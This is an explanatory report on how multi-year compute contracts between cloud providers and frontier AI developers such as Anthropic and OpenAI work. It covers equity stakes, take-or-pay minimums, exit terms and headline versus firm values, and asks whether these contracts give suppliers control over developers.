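# Compute contracts between cloud providers and AI developers: how they work without equity, and whether they concentrate control over frontier AI

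## What a compute contract is and how it differs from an investment

A compute contract is an agreement in which an AI developer pays another company to use its computing equipment, usually for several years. "Compute" is the industry's word for the processing capacity used to train AI models and run them for users. Engineers measure it in chips or arithmetic operations, while dealmakers more often use megawatts and gigawatts because the electricity supply limits how many chips a site can run. One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear power plant.

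The customers in the largest contracts are frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, rent most of the compute they use. Much of it comes from the largest cloud companies, known as hyperscalers. These are chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and by some counts Oracle. Newer firms known as neoclouds, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nscale, mainly rent out AI chips. Developers can also rent compute from a rival. SpaceX trains its own Grok models in its Colossus data centres, and in May 2026 it agreed to rent part of those data centres to Anthropic.

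The sums are very large for companies this young. Anthropic's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, had reached $900.9 billion in the 10 November 2026 version of its stock-market filing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Its revenue in the first half of that year was $16.3 billion. Several of the companies it will pay also own shares in it. Some of OpenAI's suppliers likewise own shares in OpenAI, while others only sell to it. Whether these shares affect who controls frontier AI depends on what they give a provider that the contract alone could not.

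### Why developers rent, and what they get

A young AI developer can seldom afford to build its own data centres. According to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic's computing and related infrastructure cost roughly twice what it earned from customers in the first half of 2025. Building a data centre means paying for land, a grid connection, cooling and chips long before it serves any users. A large cloud provider can cover those costs from its other businesses, and it can put the building to other uses if the developer fails.

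Committing early also benefits the developer when sales climb. A year later the same costs came to 55 percent of Anthropic's revenue, because sales had grown faster than the bill for capacity it had committed to in advance. If sales stalled, Anthropic would still owe for that capacity, while its own customers can leave at any time. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) centres on this mismatch. (An S-1 is the registration statement that a company files in the United States before it sells shares to the public.) Renting may not be permanent, since Anthropic has disclosed plans to set up its own data centres, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026).

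On 3 November 2025, for example, OpenAI (2025) announced a seven-year, $38 billion contract with Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. AWS was to supply hundreds of thousands of Nvidia graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, on a common network so that they could exchange data with little delay. OpenAI could also expand to tens of millions of ordinary processors to run AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks. AWS aimed to have all the capacity in place before the end of 2026, with room for more from 2027. OpenAI could use the machines to answer ChatGPT's users or to train new models. It was paying to use them on a schedule, with power, networking and upkeep included, but would not own them.

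The $38 billion is a headline value, the announced total of a contract, which may include optional or cancellable parts. The firm commitment, which the buyer must pay if the seller performs, can be smaller. Anthropic's firm commitments to its three hyperscalers alone total at least $276.2 billion, which it owes whether or not it uses the capacity. The industry calls this kind of commitment take-or-pay, although the buyer pays only as the providers deliver (Sean, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*).

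### What a provider gets when it also invests

In a pure supply contract, the provider receives no shares in the developer and no notes that could convert into shares. In a hybrid arrangement, the provider both sells compute to the developer and invests in it.

The fullest account of what a hybrid contains is *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law. In January 2024 the FTC ordered five companies to answer questions about three partnerships: Microsoft-OpenAI, Amazon-Anthropic and Google-Anthropic. Because the staff had to protect trade secrets, they often wrote that "at least one" partnership had a given term without saying which one.

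| Right | What FTC staff found in the three hybrids | Position under pure supply |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Providers hold significant equity. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic reportedly carry no votes | None, by definition |
| Revenue share | Providers take part of the developer's revenue, reportedly including sales through its own programming interface | The provider earns the price of the capacity |
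| Board or observer seat | Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until 2024 | A supplier has no owner's claim to a seat |
| Consultation | At least one provider's executives could advise the developer, and at least one provider got advance notice of important decisions | Only what the contract specifies, typically about delivery |
| Exclusivity | OpenAI used Microsoft as its exclusive cloud provider from 2019. Other terms demanded equal or preferential treatment | Possible, if the developer agrees |
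| Models and intellectual property | Multiple providers got access to core technology, with rights to test or commercialise it in certain cases | Needs a separate licence |
| Spending duty | The developer must spend a large part of the investment on the investor's cloud | No investment to send back, though the contract price is still due |

Of the terms in the table, only the shares and the duty to spend invested money logically require an investment. A developer could grant every other right to a company that owned no stake in it. Exclusivity is a promise about where to buy, and access to a model is a licence. An investor is well placed to ask for these rights because it negotiates when the developer needs both its cash and its chips. But a provider with scarce capacity could ask for them too, so calling a contract "pure supply" means only that the provider gets no stake in the developer.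 Whether the provider gets any of the other rights depends on the contract's terms.

A supplier that owns part of Anthropic benefits as the company's value rises, but it has less control than the size of its stake suggests and cannot vote the managers out. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock, Class N, whose holders are "primarily strategic business partners". A single share held by a company of the founders will carry 50.1 percent of the votes on matters put to stockholders generally, and a trust without financial interests will choose the majority of the board.

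The hybrids that the staff examined differed most from an ordinary sale in the information that the partners shared. One provider could see its partner's customer numbers and weekly revenue trends. Any cloud company knows what a customer uses on its machines, because it bills for that use, but it would not normally know how the customer's direct sales were going. One provider described its partnership as a "crystal ball" for the future needs of AI infrastructure, useful in deciding where to build and what to put there. Another respondent called employees embedded in the partner company "the primary vehicle" for passing on technical knowledge. At least one provider planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models.

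One parity clause required the developer to keep the models on its partner's cloud level with those on its own interface. The developer therefore could not release a new model on its own interface first, or reserve a substantially better version to draw customers to its direct service. This gave the provider a say in how models were launched, although it had no veto over their design.

In return, the developers got discounts, some much larger than those cloud companies advertise, though the staff could not tell how they compared with discounts that other big customers negotiate in private. Microsoft also built a supercomputer in 2020 for OpenAI's exclusive use. Anthropic worked with Amazon's engineers on future versions of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip, so that the hardware would suit Anthropic's models.

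The study covered only three hybrids and no pure supply contracts, and the companies' documents ran only to September 2024. The staff warned against assuming that other relationships had the same terms. Without a comparison group, this evidence cannot show that the equity produced the parity clause or the access to revenue data. Later hybrids also have not followed the exclusive pattern that Microsoft and OpenAI began with. Anthropic, whose investors include Amazon, Google and Microsoft, announced in May 2026 that Claude was available on all three of their clouds, in a funding statement published by the Singaporean state investor GIC (2026). It still described AWS as its primary cloud provider and training partner.

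### Circular spending

FTC staff used the term "circular spending" for a developer's duty to return invested money as cloud purchases. Suppose a provider pays $4 billion for shares in a developer, and the developer promises to spend $4 billion on the provider's cloud. The provider gets its cash back over the life of the contract, keeps the shares, and reports $4 billion of revenue. Its actual outlay is the cost of the chips, power and staff needed to supply the compute. The developer gets the compute but has less freedom than an ordinary investment would have given it, because it can't spend that $4 billion on a cheaper cloud.

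The sums public in January 2025 roughly fit this pattern. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic, which had committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud. Amazon had invested $8 billion, and Anthropic had committed to spend at least $4 billion on AWS, not counting whatever it promised in return for the second half of that investment. One company said publicly that separate teams had handled the investment and the cloud sale, but internal documents from several respondents suggest the two were linked. One provider listed the large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership. Another reasoned that it risked little because it could resell the infrastructure or use it internally if its partner failed.

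In newer hybrids the investment covers a smaller part of the bill. Microsoft agreed on 18 November 2025 to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which committed $30 billion to Azure, Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Even if Anthropic spent the full investment on Azure, it would cover only a sixth of the commitment, and the rest would have to come from other investors and Anthropic's customers. Amazon's $50 billion investment in OpenAI equals a little over a third of the $138 billion headline value of OpenAI's two AWS contracts. But Amazon's money arrived within months, and the contracts would cost OpenAI about $18 billion a year if spread evenly, so the investment could cover almost the first three years.

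Payments to one shareholder can make up a large share of a developer's costs. According to *Anthropic, Adding It Up* by Cape Fear Advisors, close to half of $34 billion in OpenAI costs went to Microsoft. An investor can also gain without any cash changing hands. Amazon reported a $12.3 billion increase in a single quarter, mainly from the rising value of its Anthropic stock. Anthropic's May 2026 fundraising included roughly $15 billion that hyperscalers had already promised, Fortune (2026) reported.

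### How Amazon went from OpenAI's supplier to its shareholder

Until October 2025, OpenAI could not freely buy compute from Amazon because Microsoft had a right of first refusal, which meant OpenAI had to let Microsoft bid to supply new capacity before turning to anyone else. The two companies rewrote their agreement that month. Microsoft got a 27 percent stake in OpenAI, worth about $135 billion, and access to OpenAI's technology through 2032, and it gave up its exclusive cloud rights, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Azure services. Six days after the announcement, OpenAI signed a compute contract with AWS.

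As far as outsiders can tell, OpenAI's contract with Amazon began purely as a supply agreement, under which Amazon had to provide computing capacity and OpenAI had to pay for it. OpenAI's announcement covered the chips, dates and price but didn't mention an investment.

On 27 February 2026, Amazon agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, and OpenAI enlarged its AWS contract by $100 billion over eight years. GeekWire reported from securities filings that the investment had two parts. Amazon would buy $15 billion of preferred stock by the end of March. It could buy the remaining $35 billion at any time, and had to buy it if OpenAI either started the process of going public or reached a milestone that the companies redacted from the filing. If neither had happened by the end of 2028, Amazon's obligation would end.

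Alongside the shares, Amazon acquired several commercial rights that the November announcement had not included:

- OpenAI committed to use about two gigawatts of Amazon's Trainium chips, where the earlier contract had specified Nvidia's.
- AWS became the only outside cloud company allowed to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for building and managing AI agents. Customers who buy it from OpenAI directly get it through Azure, according to *OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS*.
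- OpenAI agreed to develop customised models for Amazon's own applications, and to build with Amazon a system that lets agents on AWS keep their memory between tasks.

OpenAI gained cash, more capacity and a promise it could enforce, since either company could ask a court to make the other perform. On the day of the investment, the companies also signed a cloud services agreement and a Joint Collaboration Agreement covering their wider cooperation. The unpaid $35 billion would lapse if the collaboration agreement ended, but it was not tied to the cloud contract. While that money was outstanding, a dispute over joint products could have cost OpenAI $35 billion in funding, a risk it would not face with a supplier that had not invested in it. Outsiders cannot judge how serious the risk was, because neither agreement is public and the grounds for ending the collaboration are unknown.

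Amazon gave up that leverage within about five months. Its 31 July filing showed that it paid $13.7 billion in the second quarter and the last $21.3 billion after 30 June, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon Completes $50 Billion Investment in OpenAI*. Lee (2026) estimates in *Amazon deepens OpenAI ties with US$50B AWS expansion* that the completed investment gave Amazon about 5 percent of OpenAI. OpenAI had not gone public, and Amazon did not explain why it paid early. Amazon agreed to pay in full only after OpenAI had renegotiated its cloud terms with Microsoft in April 2026, which may explain the timing, according to the Financial Times as relayed in 张's Chinese report *500亿美元投资都完成，亚马逊持股OpenAI5%，此前已投Anthropic*. Microsoft had earlier considered legal action over the Amazon deal.

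When Amazon's deal with OpenAI was announced, Microsoft, the earlier investor, still held an exclusive licence to OpenAI's intellectual property and a share of its revenue, including revenue from partnerships with other cloud providers. Microsoft therefore received part of what OpenAI earned through Amazon. An ordinary supplier would not receive a share of what its customer earns through a competitor.

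### Which deals are pure supply

Any description of a cloud provider as a pure supplier, with no equity in the developer, should include a date, since AWS was a pure supplier to OpenAI for less than four months. Checking that description also requires looking for equity in less obvious places than the contract's announcement.

Broadcom, which designs chips with Google, leases equipment to an Anthropic subsidiary for a quarterly fee. Under an agreement effective from 31 March 2026, it accepts up to $42 billion of Anthropic's notes instead of cash for that rent. The notes normally bear 9 percent interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt each quarter instead of paying. Rijo (2026) found these terms in the contracts attached to Anthropic's S-1 (*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). Broadcom is in effect lending Anthropic the money to rent its equipment, which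 makes it an investor as well as a supplier, even if it never owns shares.

Anthropic's contracts with SpaceX look simpler. Under the terms SpaceX described, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, after a lower initial rate, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) put the total at nearly $45 billion over three years. By November there were two agreements, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026). SpaceX's description includes no shares or notes, so the contracts can be called "pure supply", but only provisionally, because a company can buy a customer's stock in a separate transaction.

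Press reports in September 2025 valued Oracle's contract with OpenAI at about $300 billion over roughly five years. Oracle had announced no stake in OpenAI, but both companies were named in January 2025 as equity backers of Stargate, a joint venture to build data centres. Investing together in Stargate does not by itself give either company a stake in the other.

| Deal | Date | Equity | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
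| Microsoft-OpenAI | From 2019, revised October 2025 | 27 percent after the revision | Hybrid |
| Amazon-OpenAI, first contract | November 2025 | None announced | Pure supply |
| Amazon-OpenAI, enlarged | From February 2026 | $50 billion, fully paid by 31 July 2026 | Changed to hybrid |
| Oracle-OpenAI | 2025 | No stake in OpenAI announced; joint backers of Stargate | Pure supply, as of 2025 |
| Google Cloud-OpenAI | 2025 | None announced; Google owns part of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival | Pure supply, as of 2025 |
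| Amazon-Anthropic | From 2023 | Up to $33 billion promised and $18 billion paid by July 2026 (张); stake capped at 12 percent (Rijo) | Hybrid |
| Google-Anthropic | From 2023 | Non-voting shares; $30 billion of funding can depend on revenue targets (Rijo) | Hybrid |
| Microsoft-Anthropic | November 2025 | Up to $5 billion | Hybrid from the start |
| Broadcom-Anthropic | March 2026 | Up to $42 billion of notes in place of rent | Hybrid, through debt |
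| SpaceX-Anthropic | May 2026 | None in SpaceX's description | Pure supply, provisionally |
| CoreWeave-OpenAI | March 2025 | OpenAI received CoreWeave shares | Pure supply, with equity in reverse |
| AMD-OpenAI | October 2025 | OpenAI received warrants over AMD shares | Pure supply of chips, with equity in reverse |

In the last two deals, the customer took a stake in the seller. CoreWeave issued OpenAI $350 million of its stock alongside a contract worth up to $11.9 billion. AMD, a chip maker, granted OpenAI warrants, which give it the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the warrants in stages as it deploys up to six gigawatts of AMD's chips and as AMD's share price reaches set targets. Neither supplier gained a claim on OpenAI, so both deals meet the definition of pure supply. The shares work more like a rebate that grows if the order helps raise the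 supplier's stock price. They also give the developer a reason to want that supplier to prosper.

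## What the contracts say about payment, delivery and exit

Outsiders can infer little from a provider's shareholding about when a developer has to pay or how it can leave. Those terms are in the supply contract, which companies rarely publish. Anthropic's listing documents are the fullest public record, because a company selling shares in the United States has to describe its large obligations. Anthropic filed the first public version on 26 October 2026 and amended it three times in November. The compute figures rose between versions. In one week the minimum Anthropic owed Google rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). By 10 November it was $121.6 billion.

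| Supplier | Type of deal | Amount | Period | What can release Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Hybrid | At least $121.6 billion (10 November) | April 2026 to July 2033 | Not reported |
| Amazon | Hybrid | At least $110.0 billion (2 November) | May 2026 to April 2036 | A serious breach that Amazon fails to repair |
| Microsoft | Hybrid | At least $49.2 billion (10 November) | November 2026 to June 2033 | Microsoft's breach, or late capacity, for the late part only |
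| SpaceX | Pure supply, provisionally | Up to $120.5 billion (26 October) | May 2026 to 2029 | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Lambda | Pure supply on the reported terms | $34.9 billion (10 November) | Six years | A missed data-centre deadline, which has already passed |
| Nscale | Pure supply on the reported terms | $45 billion (August) | Not reported | Capacity depends on Nscale finding finance |

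Much of the public detail about minimum spending comes from Anthropic's deals with Google, Amazon and Microsoft, which also own shares in it. Reports of the other three deals mention no stake in Anthropic. Sean set out most of the hyperscalers' terms from the 2 November version, and *Anthropic新增微软、谷歌云计算合同承诺逾100亿美元* (东方财富网, 2026) gave the later figures for Google and Microsoft.

### Reserved capacity and minimum spending

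A compute contract reserves capacity, often measured in megawatts or gigawatts and sometimes at a named site. Anthropic's April 2026 agreement with Amazon covers up to five gigawatts, according to Axios' *Anthropic bites back in the compute wars with Amazon partnership* (2026). Verdict reported that the SpaceX agreement began with more than 300 megawatts at the Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, and that the companies soon added a second site.

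Large sites come into service in stages, so under the contracts the bill grows with the capacity. SpaceX charged Anthropic a reduced fee in May and June 2026. Microsoft and Anthropic signed their contract in November 2025, but the spending period started a year later. Microsoft delivers the capacity in blocks, or tranches.

Once capacity is available, the developer must pay at least the minimum spend. Under the Google and Amazon contracts, it covers any shortfall with a payment called a "true-up". For example, a developer that promises to spend $10 billion over some period but uses only $7 billion worth of computing owes a true-up of $3 billion on top of the $7 billion. A busy year can make up for a slow one if the provider calculates the shortfall only at the end of the contract, but not if it does so annually.

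Anthropic's minimum payments to the three hyperscalers come to about $35 billion a year if spread evenly over the contracts' terms. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17.0 billion, or about $68 billion at an annual rate, so the payments under these three contracts alone would equal roughly half of that. Actual payments will probably start lower and rise as the providers deliver more capacity.

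### Price, and when the developer pays it

Developers get a lower price in return for a long commitment. Anthropic also rents compute under short-term commitments when demand exceeds its reserved capacity, and it disclosed that this "currently costs significantly more than comparable compute" under its multi-year contracts. It bought $5.0 billion of this short-term compute in the third quarter.

Compute and infrastructure cost Anthropic 58 cents per dollar of revenue in that quarter, up from 48 cents in the quarter before, Cape Fear Advisors calculated. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to an operating loss of $567 million. It attributed the change mainly to the short-term compute and to $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches donations. It plans to replace the short-term capacity with cheaper long-term capacity as its dedicated infrastructure comes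 online.

A provider can ask for part of the price in advance, which helps it buy chips and reassures its lenders. If it then delivers late or goes bankrupt, the developer loses the use of its money and may have to sue to get it back. Paying in arrears puts more of that risk on the provider. Anthropic's hybrid arrangement with Broadcom goes further, because Broadcom takes notes in place of rent.

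### What idle capacity costs

Under take-or-pay, the real price of compute depends on how much of it the developer uses. Each unit it uses costs the contract price divided by the share of the capacity in use. If the contract price is $1 per unit and the developer reserves 100 units, it pays $100 in every case:

| Share of capacity used | Units used | Cost of each unit used |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | $1.00 |
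| 80% | 80 | $1.25 |
| 60% | 60 | $1.67 |
| 40% | 40 | $2.50 |

A developer that uses 60 percent of the compute it reserved pays 1.67 times the contract price for each unit it uses, so the discount for committing early can disappear if demand falls short. The break-even point depends on the price of short-term compute. If short-term compute costs 1.5 times the contract price, committing is cheaper as long as the developer uses more than two-thirds of what it reserved. If it costs twice the contract price, that threshold falls to half. Anthropic has not published the premium it pays for short-term compute, so outsiders cannot calculate its break-even point.

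A frontier developer can usually use all the compute it has reserved even when sales disappoint, because training and research can absorb almost any amount. Forlini reported that Anthropic has built software that assigns work to different chips across several clouds, which makes idle capacity easier to use. But research brings in no money straight away, so a company could use all its reserved capacity and still be unable to pay for it.

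### What happens when the provider is late

A buyer does not pay for capacity it hasn't received, and some contracts also let it cancel. Under its contract with Microsoft, Anthropic can cancel any tranche that Microsoft has not delivered and keep the rest of the agreement in force. This right could well matter, because Microsoft told investors in late October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving later than planned.

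Google negotiated a fixed deadline when it rented compute from SpaceX in June 2026. The deal was pure supply on the terms SpaceX disclosed: $920 million a month until mid-2029, or about $30 billion in total. If SpaceX failed to provide access to the Nvidia chips by 30 September, Google could end the contract after a one-month grace period, according to The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026). (The amount in the headline is in Singapore dollars.)

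Lambda's contract with Anthropic shows how many companies may have to do their part before an AI developer gets its chips. Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic signs $35 bln computing deal with startup backed by Nvidia* described a six-year agreement. The computers were to go into a data centre in Nueces County, Texas. Hut 8, an infrastructure company, was developing the site, and Nvidia was to hold the lease, according to 金融界's *Anthropic再签350亿美元算力大单* (2026). Anthropic therefore relied on Lambda, which in turn needed Hut 8, a landlord and a supply of chips.

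Anthropic disclosed in the 2 November version of its filing that $34.9 billion of its commitment to Lambda would end if Lambda did not secure the lease for its facility. By 10 November, Lambda had missed the agreed deadline for the data centre, and Anthropic had the right to cancel. Anthropic said it did not currently intend to do so.

If Anthropic cancelled, it would no longer have a very large obligation, but it would have to find the same capacity elsewhere, possibly at short-term prices, while its competitors were looking too. The right to cancel is still useful if the delay is long or a better offer appears. It protects Anthropic's money better than its plans for training and releasing models, which may depend on the chips arriving on time.

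### How either side can end a contract

Once the provider has delivered, leaving becomes much harder for the developer. Anthropic can't cancel its Amazon contract unless Amazon commits an "uncured material breach". A breach is material if it defeats much of the contract's purpose, and uncured if the provider doesn't fix it in the time allowed. A short outage probably wouldn't qualify. A fall in Anthropic's sales, a cheaper offer from another provider or a better chip that Amazon doesn't sell wouldn't qualify either, because none of these is a failure by Amazon.

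SpaceX and Anthropic instead agreed that either company can end the contract on 90 days' notice, without having to show that the other has done anything wrong. This makes it easier for Anthropic to leave, but it also lets SpaceX take the capacity back.

Less is public about the exit terms in OpenAI's contracts. OpenAI's contract with AWS was a pure supply deal when OpenAI announced it in November 2025, and the announcement gave no exit terms. The deal became a hybrid in February 2026, but the companies have not published the cloud agreement from that month, so OpenAI's firm commitment could be close to the headline value or far below it.

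### Capacity that depends on conditions

Some of Anthropic's largest commitments may never result in data centres. Of the $895.4 billion total in the 2 November version, about $213.8 billion, or 24 percent, came from arrangements that one side could already terminate or that depended on conditions, such as the supplier securing "financing, facilities, or regulatory approvals".

In late August 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent capacity in West Virginia from Nscale for a reported $45 billion. Nscale has a "best efforts" duty to obtain the finance, which means it must try hard but does not promise to succeed. If it makes a proper attempt and lenders refuse, it may not have broken the contract, even though Anthropic would have no capacity.

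Neoclouds depend on outside financing more than hyperscalers do because they have less money of their own. When news of its Anthropic contract appeared, Lambda was in talks to raise up to $3 billion at a valuation of $12 billion or more. The contract was worth almost three times as much as the company. A neocloud can use a large customer's commitment to persuade lenders, but lenders will lend less readily if the customer can withdraw. The customer does not want to commit unconditionally to a provider that may not be able to build. A clause that makes the contract depend on financing lets both companies sign before the provider has raised the money.

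Anthropic warned investors that if finance becomes scarce or more expensive, capacity "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote in October that lenders had almost entirely stopped funding companies without substantial revenue outside AI data centres. His account is not neutral, because SpaceX competes with those companies to sell compute. OpenAI's chip order from Broadcom, which appears to be a supply deal with no equity involved, has run into financing trouble. The Information reported that Broadcom would finance production only if Microsoft agreed to buy about 40 percent of the chips.

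Very little of Anthropic's uncertain spending is due soon. Only $4.3 billion of the $213.8 billion was due in the year to September 2027, out of a total of $69.8 billion due that year. Anthropic will therefore owe most of its near-term bill whatever happens to the neoclouds. If their projects fail, Anthropic will run short of capacity later, when it may already have made plans that depend on that capacity.

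### Headline value, firm commitment and backlog

A contract's headline value can be far above its firm commitment, or even below it, as three of Anthropic's hybrid arrangements illustrate:

- **Google.** In May 2026 the press reported a $200 billion agreement over five years, as Semafor's *Anthropic increases spending on computing, chips* (2026) relayed. The minimum that Anthropic later disclosed was $121.6 billion over more than seven years. Anthropic also expects to use a further $125 billion to $150 billion of Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, between 2028 and 2031, but it left that estimate out of its table of obligations.
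- **Amazon.** The announcement in April was for more than $100 billion over ten years. The filed minimum was higher than that round number, at $110.0 billion.
- **Microsoft.** The original commitment was $30 billion in November 2025. A year later the minimum was $49.2 billion, after Anthropic had ordered more.

Providers report these promises as backlog. Amazon reported a backlog of roughly $578 billion for AWS at 30 September 2026, and Anthropic's minimum equals about 19 percent of that. The provider can count the money as revenue only once it has built the capacity and handed it over, and the backlog falls as it does so. Under US accounting rules, a provider should exclude from its backlog any revenue that the customer could avoid by cancelling without a substantial penalty. A contract with a 90-day exit can therefore have a huge headline value but add little to the backlog.

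The two sides' accounts of their contracts often cannot be matched. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' filings and found 18 relationships, only four of which both sides named. Akamai, a cloud company, reported a commitment from Anthropic of about $11.6 billion, apparently for pure supply, but Anthropic's prospectus did not mention Akamai. A total based on announcements can therefore count the same capacity twice or miss a contract.

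### The SpaceX agreement in figures

SpaceX's contract with Anthropic has the widest known gap between headline value and firm commitment. Under the May 2026 terms, fees of $1.25 billion a month for 36 months total $45 billion, or slightly less because fees are reduced in the first two months. The firm commitment is the $3.75 billion in fees for the 90-day notice period, about 8 percent of the headline value.

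That calculation leaves out an initial period in which neither side could give notice. Musk described the arrangement as a 180-day lease. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the first notice date was about August 2026, so the earliest exit was early November. Anthropic therefore committed at signing to about six months, at a cost of at most $7.5 billion, or 17 percent of the headline figure. From August, it would have been committed at any time only to the $3.75 billion for the notice period.

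The companies then enlarged the deal. Its maximum value had reached $84.5 billion by late September, according to documents seen by Reuters and reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). In the October filing, the deal was worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029 and was covered by two agreements with later notice dates.

| | Terms of May 2026 | Terms of October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
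| Monthly fee | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion at full delivery |
| Headline value | Nearly $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| First notice | About August 2026 | January 2027 for one agreement, March 2027 for the other |
| Earliest exit | Early November 2026 | Early April and late May 2027 |
| Three months' fees | $3.75 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Three months' fees as a share of the headline | 8% | 8% |

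The share stayed the same, but the cost of a three-month notice period rose by about two and a half times. Anthropic also has to wait longer before it can give notice. At the start of November 2026, five months remained before it could leave the first agreement and seven before it could leave the second. The split of the monthly fee between the two agreements is not public, so the amount Anthropic would owe before it could leave both can only be estimated as a range. If SpaceX had already delivered all the capacity, that range would be $15.5 billion to $21.7 billion, or 13 to 18 percent of the headline value. Anthropic would owe less if some of the capacity was still ramping up.

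Anthropic's maximum spending with SpaceX is almost the same as its minimum with Google, so a ranking of suppliers by announced value would place the two side by side. If Anthropic decided to leave both in spring 2027, it would soon stop paying SpaceX but would still owe Google the rest of its minimum commitment, which runs to 2033.

Flexible capacity can cost more, and SpaceX may be an example. Bloomberg identified Anthropic as the unnamed customer that provided 34.5 percent of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue, according to *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026). That share is about $5.0 billion, which is also the amount Anthropic spent on its more expensive short-term compute, but neither company has confirmed that these were the same payments. Even if they were, Anthropic may not have been paying extra for the freedom to leave, since Musk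 wrote that "the short term was our request, not Anthropic's".

### Customers who can leave

By contrast, few of Anthropic's own customers have promised to keep buying. Kahn reported that roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay based on usage. At the end of June, Anthropic's backlog was about $10.8 billion, or about 1 percent of its $900.9 billion in purchase and lease obligations.

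Anthropic has started to shift some of this risk to its customers. It offers businesses lower prices if they sign multi-year contracts with a minimum spend that they cannot cancel, much like its own contracts with suppliers. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 percent at the end of September, which means that existing customers were paying roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. This is good evidence of current demand, but it doesn't oblige anyone to keep buying until 2033.

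Anthropic owes $70.7 billion of the $900.9 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, slightly more than its third-quarter revenue at an annual rate. According to EconoTimes, it expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. That averages about $117 billion a year after the first 12 months. If Anthropic kept spending 58 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute, it would need sales of about $200 billion a year, three times the current rate. Williams (2026) likewise concludes in *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* that annual revenue has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

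Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that buying too little capacity sends customers to competitors, while buying too much could leave the company unable to pay. He said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it could still meet its obligations if demand fell short.

Anthropic also held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and could borrow another $14.8 billion, together enough to cover the first year's commitments twice. The greater danger is a slowdown that lasts several years. If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level, it would fall about $49 billion a year short of the average compute bill from late 2027, even before salaries. Ending the SpaceX agreements and cancelling the Lambda contract would reduce the gap, but Anthropic would still owe the minimums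 to Google, Amazon and Microsoft.

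## The case that providers gain control over the developers they supply

A developer that owes its suppliers money until 2033 has to keep dealing with them, even if they own none of its shares. Critics of the large cloud companies argue that this dependence is a form of control. A provider with enough leverage could raise a developer's costs, slow its releases or favour a competitor, and the developer would accept this because leaving would cost even more.

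Lina Khan, then chair of the FTC, wrote in 2023 that dominant firms could use their control of cloud services and computing power against the companies that need them, "picking winners and losers in ways that further entrench their dominance". FTC staff quoted her in their January 2025 report on cloud partnerships. In July 2025, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) found that Amazon and Microsoft had significant market power in cloud services, a finding it restated in *Actions on cloud and business software*. Each company took between 30 and 40 percent of British cloud spending, which totalled £10.5 billion in 2024, according to Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025).

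Few companies build frontier models, so weakening even one would matter a great deal. In *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, because training a model costs much more than serving each extra user. They advised regulators to watch for vertical integration, in which one company owns successive stages of production, such as the data centres and the models trained in them.

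### Raising the price once a developer depends on the provider

Hold-up means demanding better terms from a partner because it has invested in the relationship and now depends on it. Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, illustrated it with a printing press. A publisher agrees to pay $5,500 a day for a press that the owner installs nearby. The owner spends $1,500 a day running the press and $4,000 a day paying for it, and so breaks even. Once the press is installed, the next-best customer would pay only $3,500 a day, so the publisher can threaten to leave unless the owner accepts slightly more than that. The owner could lose almost $2,000 a day.

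The owner can also hold up the publisher. A newspaper that misses an edition loses a lot of money, so the owner could report breakdowns or high maintenance costs and ask for more than $5,500. The publisher would find it hard to prove in court that the owner was lying. Even a threat to clearly breach the contract can work if the newspaper can't print during the legal dispute.

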